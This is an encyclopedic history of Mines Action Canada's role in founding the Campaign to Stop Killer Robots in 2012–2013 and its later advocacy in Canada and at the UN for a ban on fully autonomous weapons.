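# Mines Action Canada and the founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

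## What Mines Action Canada is, and how seven organizations formed the campaign in October 2012

Mines Action Canada (MAC) is a disarmament organization based in Ottawa. It began in 1994 as a coalition of Canadian groups working against landmines. In October 2012, MAC and six other non-governmental organizations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty against weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has member organizations in 71 countries, according to MAC's *Biennial Report* (2025).

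### A landmine coalition

*The Mines Action Coalition* (1996), an account by Science for Peace, a fellow Canadian peace group, describes MAC when it was still small, with a steering committee drawn from its member organizations, a part-time coordinator named Celina Tuttle and a membership contribution of $200. The coalition wanted Canada to support a total ban on anti-personnel mines, give more help to mine clearance abroad, and stop producing and exporting mines. It mailed information packages to every member of Parliament, met officials, and had a representative on the Canadian delegations to two international conferences in 1995. The foreign minister, André Ouellet, then declared that Canada should destroy its stockpile and ban the weapon. Science for Peace gave MAC some of the credit for this shift. In January 1996 the government announced a moratorium on the production, export and operational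 use of anti-personnel mines.

Some 17 years later, MAC had over 35 member organizations, in fields from mine clearance to labour and health, according to the campaign's launch statement, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Mines Action Canada, 2013). It was the Canadian partner of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. In 2003 it had also helped to found the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned against weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Paul Hannon, MAC's executive director since July 1998, led the merger of the two coalitions in 2011, according to his Mines Action Canada biography. Each coalition had won its treaty by then. Hannon's *The Legacy of the Fight to Ban Landmines and Cluster Munitions* reports that 122 countries signed the landmine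 ban in Ottawa in December 1997 and 94 signed the cluster munition ban in Oslo in December 2008.

Campaigners call the approach behind both treaties humanitarian disarmament. It starts from the harm a weapon does to civilians, whereas older arms control started from the military balance between states, and it aims to ban the weapon completely. Its supporters argue that strong treaties come from a large majority of willing governments working with international organizations and NGOs, because a consensus rule lets the least willing governments block the rest.

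### The weapons in question

In 2013, the campaign used the term "fully autonomous weapon", popularly known as a "killer robot", for a weapon that, once launched, would find and attack its own targets with no further human involvement. Mines Action Canada explains on its website that such a weapon would choose targets using sensors, algorithms and artificial intelligence. The definition excludes armed drones like those the United States flew over Pakistan, because a person watching a screen decides what they hit.

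The edges of the category are less clear. Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, described campaigners discussing systems that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. These systems are highly autonomous, but the campaigners could still see them as useful and acceptable. Conversely, a person who only presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on adds very little to the decision. The campaign therefore came to want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person's involvement in an attack must be more than a formality.

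MAC's case against the weapons rests partly on the law of armed conflict, which requires an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians. MAC argues that a machine lacks the judgement to do so, that nobody would clearly be responsible for its mistakes, and that governments would go to war more readily with fewer of their own soldiers at risk. Some roboticists reply that machines may one day protect civilians better than soldiers do. Several of the founders preferred the moral objection that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. The roboticists' reply is much weaker against that objection than against an argument about error rates.

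### The calls for a ban before October 2012

Four academics made the first organized appeal. In September 2009 the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow met in Sheffield, one of them by electronic link, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for an urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots and listed a prohibition of armed autonomous systems among the things to consider. The outright demand came a year later, when a majority of participants at a workshop in Berlin voted for a statement that a future arms control regime should prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robot weapons. Twenty-one people signed it. They also wanted limits on the number, range and payload of remotely controlled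 armed vehicles and a ban on robotic weapons in space, which made their programme wider than the campaign's would be.

Jody Williams came to the subject through drones. Most of her article *Borderless Battlefield* (Williams, 2011) is about the legality and morality of American drone strikes, but near the end she argued that machines with no person in control "should be banned outright". The Dutch peace organization IKV Pax Christi followed in May 2011 with a report, *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?*, in which Oudes and Zwijnenburg (2011) insisted that humans must remain in control in war and that computers must never make the decisions. They did not call for a ban, but asked for a debate before the Netherlands had to decide whether to buy armed robots.

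In March 2012 Article 36, a British NGO that works on the harm weapons cause, called for an international ban. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes it as the first NGO to do so. That is true only if ICRAC is considered a group of scholars rather than an NGO, because the Berlin statement came well over a year earlier. The campaign's own history counts ICRAC as an NGO. According to Article 36's *Killer Robots*, some of its staff also belonged to ICRAC.

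Meanwhile, private contacts between ICRAC and other NGOs had been growing. In *Armed military robots*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled that Richard Moyes, a veteran of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns who later helped run Article 36, approached ICRAC early and took its concerns to other NGOs. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch, a much larger organization, asked ICRAC how autonomous weapons affected the law of armed conflict, and the two began to work together.

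No known document records any work by MAC on autonomous weapons before October 2012. In the launch statement, the profiles of Article 36, IKV Pax Christi and the Nobel Women's Initiative (Williams's organization) list earlier reports, articles or calls about robots, while MAC's profile mentions only landmines and cluster munitions.

### Four days in New York

At the founding meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, representatives of seven NGOs discussed a coordinated effort and agreed to form the steering committee of a new campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* (2013) names all seven.

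| Founder | What it was in 2012 | Earlier work on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | International group of scientists and other scholars | Proposed a prohibition, 2009 and 2010 |
| Article 36 | British NGO on weapons and law | Called for a ban, March 2012 |
| Human Rights Watch | International human rights organization | Worked with ICRAC from February 2012 |
| IKV Pax Christi | Dutch peace organization | Report urging human control, May 2011 |
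| Mines Action Canada | Canadian landmine coalition | None known |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | Group founded by Williams and five other laureates | Williams's article, 2011 |
| Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs | Organization opposed to weapons of mass destruction | None listed in the launch statement |

The date suited everyone's travel because Human Rights Watch was holding a Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns Summit in the same city on 20 and 21 October. The summit was timed for the twentieth anniversary of the landmine campaign and for the autumn session of the First Committee, the United Nations General Assembly's committee on disarmament. More than ninety people came. The participant list in Article 36's *Campaigners meet to discuss disarmament as humanitarian action* (2012) includes six of the seven founders and Jayantha Dhanapala, president of the seventh, Pugwash.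 Campaigns on nuclear, chemical, biological and uranium weapons also took part.

*Working together to advance humanitarian disarmament* (2012), the communiqué of the Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns Summit, does not mention autonomous weapons. Its signatories, including MAC and ICRAC, urged states to act on "existing and emerging issues of concern", and robots could at most fall under "emerging". They also asked governments to accept that disarmament succeeds through the will of an overwhelming majority, and to give civil society a real role in negotiations. Human Rights Watch did mention "killer robots" in its own press release, where its goals included stopping their development, stopping incendiary weapons and securing respect for the existing bans.

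On Monday 22 October a delegation took the communiqué to Angela Kane, the UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. According to UNODA (2012), the UN's disarmament office, its members came from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, Human Rights Watch, IKV Pax Christi and MAC. The delegation delivered a general appeal about disarmament. Three of the four organizations had agreed three days earlier to campaign against killer robots, but nothing in UNODA's account indicates that the visit was the new coalition's first approach to the United Nations. MAC's place in the delegation is better evidence of its standing among landmine campaigners than of any work on robots.

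### Who counts as a founder

In their June 2013 editorial, Altmann and colleagues, who had founded ICRAC, listed six organizations at the October meeting and left out MAC. This seems to be a mistake, because the campaign's own account of the same year names MAC, the launch statement puts the number of founders at seven, and MAC's website says that it founded the campaign "with six other organizations". The editorial was also introducing a journal issue and didn't need a complete list. Still, MAC would have been the easiest group to forget because it had no earlier record on the subject.

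MAC's website dates the campaign's founding to 2012, but its biennial report for 2023 to 2025 calls MAC a founding member "in 2013". The dates probably differ because the seven organizations agreed to campaign in October 2012 and went public in London in April 2013. The earlier date is the relevant one for determining who founded the campaign.

The term "founder" has also come to be used more broadly. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief Japan joined the steering committee soon after the New York meeting, bringing it to nine members by the launch. The campaign's report for 2020 calls all ten organizations then on the committee founders. This recognizes early or long service but blurs the difference between joining the committee and creating it. According to the campaign's 2013 account, seven organizations, including MAC, decided to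 form the campaign.

### Why landmine groups took up the cause

The academics knew they needed help. According to Wareham's record, Sharkey told the campaign's first conference that years of papers and interviews had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". Asaro said ICRAC had looked to the landmine treaty from the beginning and concluded that it needed NGOs, though its members had only "a very sketchy idea" of what NGOs did. Williams was so alarmed by what she found while writing about drones that she resolved to bring NGOs together, as she had against landmines.

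The political scientist Charli Carpenter's work on how advocacy groups choose their causes suggests why the NGOs formed the campaign in 2012 and not before. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she uses the campaign as an example to argue that a few large organizations in effect vet the agenda for the rest. Smaller groups had largely ignored the call for a ban until Human Rights Watch adopted it, and then joined readily. An excerpt from her book on the blog Duck of Minerva describes a similar unevenness in global health, where HIV/AIDS became a leading cause while pneumonia gets limited attention. She argues that need alone doesn't determine which causes are taken up, or campaigners would have turned first to depleted uranium munitions, which people already blamed for illness in war zones. The coalition against uranium weapons attended the New York summit, but no comparable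 new campaign for its cause came out of it.

By the campaign's dates, seven organizations formed the steering committee in October 2012, before Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its report calling for a ban, in November. Carpenter puts the report first and says nine organizations joined a steering committee within a month. Her argument still holds, because Human Rights Watch had been working on the issue since February and had convened the summit around which the founders gathered. Article 36 fits her argument less well, because it was a small organization and called for a ban eight months before Human Rights Watch published its own call. But its director, Thomas Nash, had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition until 2011, and Moyes had been a co-chair. The idea seems to have spread through people who had already won two treaties together, regardless of the size of their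 current employer.

A rival explanation is that killer robots raise an old problem in a more elaborate form, which landmine groups were well placed to recognize. Bolton, Nash and Moyes point out in *Ban autonomous armed robots* that a landmine goes off automatically when its victim comes near, so it can rarely be used in a way that spares civilians. MAC's outlook fits this explanation well enough, since an older mission statement, kept in a directory at James Madison University, commits it to a ban on mines and on "other weapons which function like anti-personnel mines". But its examples are cluster bombs and certain anti-vehicle mines, and MAC is not known to have done anything about robots during the three years in which ICRAC was asking for help.

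Precedent made the cause look winnable. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch reminded the first conference that states had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had fielded them, so campaigners need not wait for victims. When the campaign went public, Hannon drew a similar lesson from landmines, arguing that governments should act before a crisis. Personal ties probably mattered most for MAC, which came to the issue late. Goose chaired the merged landmine and cluster munition coalition at the time of the launch, and Hannon has served as vice-chair of its governance board. No published account identifies who invited MAC to the meeting of 19 October, but its closest colleagues were already taking part.

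## The London launch of April 2013 and Mines Action Canada's part in it

Six months after the founding meeting in New York, the campaign launched publicly in London. On Monday 22 April 2013 the steering committee held a conference for other NGOs, and on Tuesday 23 April it met journalists and members of Parliament. MAC sent only its executive director, Paul Hannon, who helped run a workshop on Monday. He does not appear in any known account of Tuesday's events.

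### Two days in London

The conference, held at Amnesty International UK's Human Rights Action Centre, was meant to explain the issue to groups that might join and to collect ideas for a first work plan. The international version of the launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), gives the attendance as 60 people from 33 NGOs. Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, reported about 65 people from 30 NGOs in August 2013, but her list of participants has only 58 names and includes four organizations that were observers, not NGOs. The meeting was small by any of these counts, and mostly British. Thirteen of the organizations present had already joined the campaign.

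Jody Williams reminded the audience that the landmine campaign had held its first NGO conference in the same city twenty years earlier. She said people had called a landmine ban impossible then and were now calling killer robots inevitable. She expected the new work to be harder. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch set out a plan closely modelled on the landmine campaign, with a wide coalition of NGOs, a core group of sympathetic governments, and help from the Red Cross and UN agencies. He doubted that anyone could stop the general move towards more autonomy in weapons, but he thought campaigners could force governments to set a limit before people no longer had any part in the decision.

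On Tuesday morning Williams, Goose and the roboticist Noel Sharkey spoke at a news conference that Thomas Nash of Article 36 chaired at the Frontline Club. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) describes what followed. A talking robot named David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square, and British NGOs delivered a letter asking Prime Minister David Cameron to clarify the government's policy and support a treaty. In the afternoon the campaigners briefed members of both houses of Parliament. Lord West, a retired admiral, told them he found the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets "quite abhorrent" and wanted it made illegal worldwide.

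The Ministry of Defence told journalists that it had no plans to replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems. It added that a human operator oversees Phalanx, a naval gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. As quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, the ministry did not address the request for a treaty.

Human Rights Watch and Article 36 did most of the work of organizing the launch. Wareham of Human Rights Watch designed the conference and organized it with her colleague Kate Castenson and with Laura Boillot of Article 36. Article 36 also arranged the second day's events. The launch statement lists nine spokespersons, all from Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC or the Nobel Women's Initiative. The other five members of the steering committee, including MAC, had none, so Hannon's absence from the list probably reflects a division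 of labour rather than a judgement on MAC. One of the nine, Nash, was working at MAC when he coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, according to *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019).

### Hannon's workshop

Hannon and Boillot led the workshop on national campaigning, and Hannon reported the results to the full conference. Participants discussed what campaigners were already doing in their own countries, what they planned to do, and what they needed.

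Much of the existing activity was media work. Several groups planned to lobby members of parliament to make their governments state a policy, and in one country campaigners were working with parliamentary staff to request a scientific study. Groups that coordinated nationally tended to form loose networks rather than formal national campaigns. They saw the international campaign as an umbrella for groups working in their own way in each country, as they had on landmines and cluster munitions.

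Their needs came from campaigning against weapons that did not yet exist. They asked for more information about the threat and about exactly what the campaign wanted to ban. They also wanted clear messages with "very simple asks", images for social media, and some humour, since the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" made people laugh but also got their attention. They didn't want the campaign to lose its emotional side once the policy work began. Someone suggested studying environmental groups, which also have to persuade people to act on a harm that may be years away.

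The participants also urged the steering committee to keep the campaign moving and "not be afraid to coordinate". This fits with their preference for loose networks, because a small national group with no expertise in robotics can choose its own tactics but needs someone else to supply the research and the wording. MAC was both a national group with no known earlier work on robots and a member of the committee that would do the coordinating. Wareham's report doesn't indicate which of these views were Hannon's, because the workshop rules barred attributing remarks to individual speakers.

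### Two versions of one statement

The launch statement on MAC's website is almost identical to the international version, but MAC added two sentences from Hannon between the paragraph on a forthcoming UN report and a quotation from Nash. Hannon said the "Canadian led" work against landmines had taught an important lesson, that governments should act before a weapon causes a worldwide crisis. Even this version doesn't list him as a spokesperson.

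The words "Canadian led" explain the addition. A Canadian group talking to Canadian journalists and officials can present the new cause as a continuation of something the country is proud of, while an international coalition has no reason to flatter one government. Hannon also used the precedent in a slightly unusual way. The landmine treaty came after mines had injured very large numbers of people, so he was citing it partly as an example of acting too late.

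Other members also adapted the message. In its own release, Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted only Goose, gave several paragraphs to its report *Losing Humanity* and discussed a new American policy on autonomous weapons. MAC's change was smaller, but the larger organizations could not easily have made it for MAC. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, now recommends the same approach. It advises campaigns to appeal to Canada through its leadership on landmines, and argues that officials and voters listen more readily to national groups than to outsiders. Hannon was one of the fourteen campaigners the clinic interviewed, so the advice may partly reflect his own experience.

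### The case for a ban

In its launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked states to pre-emptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws. The campaign objected in principle to letting machines make lethal decisions, and it gave four main arguments, three of which MAC also makes.

One argument was about human judgement. An attacker must tell soldiers from civilians and also judge proportionality, weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. The campaign argued that a machine could not understand context well enough to do either, and concluded that the weapons "would not meet the requirements of the laws of war". Human Rights Watch was more careful in its own release, describing the weapons as unlikely to meet the key provisions of those laws in the most common battlefield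 environments of the time. This weaker claim is easier to defend because it would still hold if a machine could attack lawfully in some case, perhaps that of a warship alone at sea.

The second argument was about accountability. If a robot killed civilians unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer was responsible. Victims would see nobody punished, and the people who built and used the weapons would have less reason to make them safe. Sharkey told the conference that military commanders had told him they did not want such devices because they would have to answer for what the machines did. Their objection suggests that they expected the existing chain of command to hold them responsible. A government could try to settle the question by making commanders legally liable, though it may seem unfair to punish someone for an attack they could not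 have foreseen.

The campaign's other two arguments concerned the behaviour of states. If one country deployed the weapons, others might feel forced to abandon their own restraint, and money and military doctrine would soon make the process hard to reverse. The campaign also shared MAC's worry that governments would go to war more readily. Both arguments would still apply if the weapons became very accurate. But the second applies equally to remotely controlled drones, which the campaign was not trying to ban. Several groups at the conference worked against drones, and Wareham promised to be careful about how the campaign spoke of them. Peter Asaro of ICRAC added that opposing autonomous weapons did not commit anyone to accepting remotely controlled ones.

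### Objections and replies

One workshop at the conference covered the opponents' case. Nash, who reported on it, admitted that the campaigners did not always have a "slam-dunk" answer. Within the armed forces, he said, supporters of autonomy seemed to work in research and development or, to his surprise, as military lawyers, while those who did the fighting tended to resist it.

The hardest objection was that autonomous weapons might one day protect civilians better than soldiers do, and that armies might then have a duty to use them. Campaigners gave three replies.

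- The lawyers in the legal workshop appealed to precaution: governments should not wait to find out whether the optimists are right, because by then the weapons would exist.
- Asaro's group compared probabilities. Machines that reliably spare civilians are unlikely, whereas the spread of dangerous ones is very likely.
- The same group preferred an argument from rights, that it is wrong to let a machine decide to end someone's life however well it performs.

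The first two replies depend on predictions about technology, and a run of good test results would weaken them. The third does not depend on such predictions, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the number of deaths is what matters. Goose expected the moral argument to be the one that "carries the day", but the launch statement put the legal argument first in its list of detailed concerns.

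A related objection was that the weapons would keep a country's own soldiers safe. Nash's group responded by asking who should bear the risks of war, since removing all danger from soldiers may shift it onto civilians.

Others argued that a new treaty would add nothing, because existing law already forbids commanders to use a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. The campaigners replied that states had needed special treaties before, when general rules failed to control a particular weapon. They also expected a treaty to create more stigma and stronger enforcement. Their best argument was that the law of armed conflict mainly governs use, while a treaty could also prohibit development and production. A treaty could apply outside war too, and several participants wanted a ban "under any circumstances" so that it would cover policing.

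The reply on verification was much less detailed. Critics pointed out that a military could install the software for full autonomy at the last minute, and that inspectors might not be able to tell an autonomous weapon from a nearly autonomous one. Nash's group answered that there would be ways to check compliance and that other treaties offered many models, but Wareham's report does not describe a method. The conference's list of research needs included "how to verify a ban", in effect an admission that the campaign did not yet know how.

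Campaigners were also unsure what a ban should cover. Richard Moyes of Article 36 reported a worry that wherever they set the boundary, they would seem to approve of whatever fell outside it. They responded by insisting that governments keep meaningful human control over each individual attack and show that they had it. They left the definition of the banned weapon for later, reasoning that treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last. This was sensible diplomacy, but it left national campaigners without the plain description of the weapon that they had asked for in Hannon's workshop.

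### How far the landmine model applies

Days before the launch, Goose told a reporter that the new coalition would work much like the ones against landmines and cluster munitions, according to IPS's *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines* (2013). He cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a weapon in advance.

In the closing session, Brian Wood of Amnesty International, which had just joined the campaign, questioned the comparison with landmines. He said that dozens of countries had made landmines and the technology was simple, while only the United States, Israel, Russia, China and South Korea were developing robotic weapons. A treaty would require bringing those states into the negotiations and convincing them that a ban was their safest course, for example because rivals could steal the technology or hack the weapons. He advised also looking at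 arms control for weapons of mass destruction, outer space and cyber warfare. He thought that a process outside the United Nations, like the one that produced the landmine treaty, "could be very difficult given who are making these things".

Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, added three differences between landmines and autonomous weapons. Everyone knew what a landmine was, so states could agree on a ban before they settled the definition. With autonomous weapons the definition would almost certainly have to come first, since some existing guided missiles arguably select their own targets. Pictures of people maimed by mines had shamed governments into acting, but autonomous weapons had no victims to photograph. Finally, armies in the 1990s had newer ways to do most of what mines did, while autonomous weapons might prove very valuable, especially in fights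 too fast for people to follow. The third difference is probably the most serious, because a campaign can improve its definitions and publicity but can do little about a weapon's usefulness.

Boillot told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that earlier campaigns had relied heavily on victims' perspectives and that "we can't do that with killer robots". The two researchers argue that NGOs kept using the landmine approach because it suited the skills, contacts and careers of the people who had learned it, even where it suited the weapon less well. Some of their details are unreliable. For example, they date the founding meeting to November 2012, a month later than the campaign's own records do. But their account fits MAC well, since MAC joined the steering committee through its landmine work rather than any expertise in robots.

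A criticism of the campaign's legal argument comes from closer to the campaign, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* by the political scientists Rosert and Sauer. They point out that the objection to landmines, that they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, implies that an autonomous weapon becomes acceptable once it can make the distinction, which a computer, unlike a mine, might learn to do. They would put human dignity first instead. Sauer is a member of ICRAC, and the argument resembles what Goose and Asaro had said in London, so it is a criticism of the campaign's emphasis more than of its members' beliefs.

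No campaigner appears to have published a direct reply to Rosert and Sauer. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic continued to argue from precedent, but Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) mostly compared procedure. It recommended four features of earlier treaty talks: a common purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines and the inclusion of all interested parties. This is a better use of the landmine example, because a voting rule can work for weapons that have little in common, but it doesn't address Wood's point about the states that make the weapons.

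Charli Carpenter, who studies advocacy groups, has defended the landmine route most directly. In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, published in World Politics Review, she conceded that the harm from autonomous weapons was more speculative and that, unlike earlier pre-emptive bans, this one had no major power behind it. She also cited Rosert and Sauer on the difficulty of agreeing what exactly is wrong with the weapons. But she argued that campaigners should leave the consensus-bound talks in Geneva for a separate treaty, as they did with landmines, because such treaties change the behaviour even of countries that refuse to sign. She expected a government to take the lead soon. By May 2026, states had not begun to negotiate a treaty, in Geneva or elsewhere.

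Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security, according to the Harvard clinic. Under the treaty, 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the withdrawals suggest that some governments gave up mines partly because they did not expect to need them, and that stigma is less effective when a country feels threatened. Hannon, by then retired from MAC, told the clinic's interviewers that people were starting to feel they could use inhumane weapons "with impunity".

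## Mines Action Canada's advocacy in Canada and at the United Nations

After the London launch, MAC represented the campaign in Canada. MAC started on 9 July 2013 with an online petition, Keep Killer Robots Fiction. People who signed it asked the government to prohibit fully autonomous weapons in Canada immediately and to support a pre-emptive worldwide ban. MAC described the petition as the first action in Canada in support of the campaign. Thirteen years later, the government opposes these weapons in principle but has not fully met either demand.

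### The experts' appeal and the Ottawa events

In October 2013, 14 experts based in Canada joined an appeal by ICRAC for a ban on robot weapons. The appeal had 272 signatures from engineers, roboticists and computer scientists in 37 countries, who saw no clear scientific evidence that the weapons could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality (ICRAC, 2013). Mines Action Canada (MAC) publicized the Canadian names in a post that quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, in favour of a ban. MAC also pointed out that Canada had no policy on the weapons and hoped that the government would consult the signatories when it wrote one.

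MAC organized a Canadian launch on 28 and 29 April 2014, a year after the London launch (University of Ottawa, 2014; Stop Killer Robots, *Outreach in Ottawa, Canada*, 2014). The launch included a breakfast briefing for parliamentarians, a press conference, a public talk at City Hall and a meeting of Ottawa NGOs. Hannon appeared with Asaro, Wareham and Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Kerr wrote in the *Ottawa Citizen* that the danger was people voluntarily handing control to machines, not a robot uprising. The Canadian Press and two Ottawa newspapers covered the press conference.

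MAC wanted Canada to take an active part in the first international talks on the subject, which were due to start in Geneva two weeks later. On 15 November 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that works by consensus, had agreed to hold the talks. Canada attended, but it had backed the proposal five months before MAC's Ottawa events, so its attendance is weak evidence of MAC's influence.

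### Clearpath's pledge

On 13 August 2014, Clearpath Robotics, a company with 56 employees in Kitchener, Ontario, promised not to manufacture "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) includes the full open letter by Ryan Gariepy, the company's co-founder and chief technical officer. The campaign believed no company had made such a pledge before.

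Clearpath's promise ruled out only systems in which no person makes the final decision to take a potentially lethal action. The company had worked for the Canadian and American defence departments and intended to go on supplying armed forces with autonomous machines, especially for logistics, reconnaissance and search and rescue. Gariepy conceded that a computer might be less likely than a soldier to make a rash decision under fire, but he didn't think it could judge whether an attack was proportionate or step in against an inhumane order.

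MAC welcomed the pledge, but there is no evidence that MAC prompted it. HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies* credits Clearpath's "own soul-searching research". Gariepy told Morley, in *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, that the issue had kept coming up, and he cited the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity*, a popular book on military robots and a textbook by the roboticist Ron Arkin. He didn't mention MAC. His letter did name the campaign, so the coalition clearly influenced him, and MAC's Ottawa events less than four months earlier may have helped. Clearpath took its name from an early plan to build mine-clearing robots, according to The New Atlantis (2015). That would have been a natural link to a landmine organization, but no known account describes contact between Clearpath and MAC before the pledge.

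Clearpath's pledge was still useful to MAC because the company could lose business over it. Gariepy expected to forgo some military contracts, though he also found that engineers applying for jobs were interested in the company's position. MAC later cited Clearpath when it asked politicians to take the lead. By 2021, it could also point to hundreds of other company leaders and founders who had supported a ban.

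### What Canada's governments said and did

At the CCW in November 2013, a Canadian official called fully autonomous weapons "an emerging issue" that needed more thought. The Liberal Party went a little further before the 2015 election. Mines Action Canada's *2016* (2016) quotes a written answer in which the party promised to work with experts and civil society on "appropriate policies" for the weapons' use and spread. The party did not promise a ban. Its answer was probably a reply to a MAC questionnaire, since MAC regularly surveys parties before elections. Three months after the party won, MAC noted that the new government still had no policy.

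In 2017 five Canadian specialists wrote an open letter asking Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to join the call for a ban and take a leading position at the UN. Kerr led the effort with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. The University of Ottawa's *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* presents the letter, which more than 200 members of the Canadian research community supported, according to the university. Kerr had spoken at MAC's launch, but MAC did not co-write the letter.

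The government came closest to MAC's position on 13 December 2019. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (2019), Trudeau told François-Philippe Champagne to "advance international efforts to ban" the development and use of autonomous weapons. According to The Ploughshares Monitor's *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020), Canada had previously argued that weapons making their own decisions were already illegal, so a ban was unnecessary. MAC called the instruction "pretty big news". It asked Champagne to draw up a strategy with the ministers responsible for defence, industry, public safety and justice, and to give diplomats enough time and money. It thought a ban was possible within two or three years with that support.

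No published record explains how the instruction got into the letter. MAC had been asking for something like it since 2013, but the researchers made a similar request in 2017. It is reasonable to credit Canadian advocates as a group, but not MAC in particular.

Little came of the instruction. In February 2020 officials sent the minister a memorandum that did not ask him for a decision. Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020) lists it as "for information". Canada did not speak during a week of CCW sessions that September, according to *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*, an article by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares. MAC delivered a statement to the September meeting. Before the 2021 election, MAC asked the parties how they would advance a ban. The Bloc Québécois gave clear support. The Liberals referred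 MAC to their platform, which did not mention the subject.

Canada set out its position most fully in 2024, in *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It opposed fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would make it hard to trace who was responsible for a decision, an argument MAC also makes. But it thought that a weapon without appropriate human involvement would already break the law of armed conflict, so it found it "unclear at this stage" what gaps a new treaty would fill. Canada had kept its pre-2019 legal argument and added an explicit objection to the weapons.

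Canada and MAC disagree about whether existing law is clear and strong enough. Canada relies on legal reviews, in which each government checks its own new weapons. Hannon had told the CCW in April 2015 that such reviews and current law would not be sufficient. His view seems stronger on this point, since Canada itself wrote that states had yet to agree on what "human involvement" means. Until they do, two governments can review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

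Canada's later statements were no firmer. In October 2025, its delegation told the First Committee that it was encouraged by progress in the Geneva talks but did not call for a treaty (Government of Canada, *Statement by Canada*, 2025). *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026) reported that the Canadian military's AI strategy requires a "human in the loop" in any use of lethal force. That covers part of what the 2013 petitioners wanted, but a government can rewrite a strategy far more easily than a law. Reevely also doubted that Canada could hold to the principle while the United States and China race to automate. In July 2026 the legal scholar Craig Martin described Canada's approach as "studied ambiguity". His *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Martin, 2026) argued that the draft text under discussion in Geneva already matched most of what Canada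 said it wanted, and that Canada should support negotiations.

### A kit, young campaigners and an engineering class

Erin Hunt, MAC's programme officer in 2014 and later its executive director, wrote a campaigners' kit in 2019. National groups had asked for this kind of shared material at Hannon's London workshop.

MAC's other tools were mostly for students and young people. In 2015 it ran a youth video contest and released the winning entries just before CCW members decided whether to continue their talks. The winner was a student at Florida State University. MAC's largest youth programme, the Mine Action Fellows, had over 150 members aged 18 to 30 in 50 countries by March 2025. Its monthly lessons and small grants were overwhelmingly about landmines and cluster munitions, but some Fellows attended a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, where they spoke at a side event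 and delivered a statement for Stop Killer Robots. In the year to March 2025, MAC spent $360,246 on youth programmes and $15,383 on advocacy, excluding staff costs.

MAC also worked with a first-year engineering design class at the University of Ottawa, run with Jason Millar, who holds a research chair in the ethics of robotics and AI. MAC acted as the students' client. For two semesters, students built virtual-reality worlds in which autonomous weapons were common in war and policing. In the third, they programmed a small commercial robot to play a game that the player could not win, to demonstrate the campaign's nine ethical concerns. The class gave MAC exhibits for its advocacy and introduced the issue to people who might one day be asked to build such systems. MAC has not published any measure of whether the class changed the students' views. MAC's *Pages tagged "Killer Robots"* also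 lists a parliamentary petition from March 2023 and a September 2025 post by Hunt on bringing student voices to the UN talks.

### Lobbying at the United Nations

MAC's early work in Geneva drew on its knowledge of earlier treaties. Just before the first CCW meeting in May 2014, it gave delegates a memorandum on the convention's ban on blinding laser weapons. Campaigners had used this precedent since London, but it had particular force in Geneva because the governments there were parties to the convention. MAC updated the memorandum for the next meeting, in April 2015.

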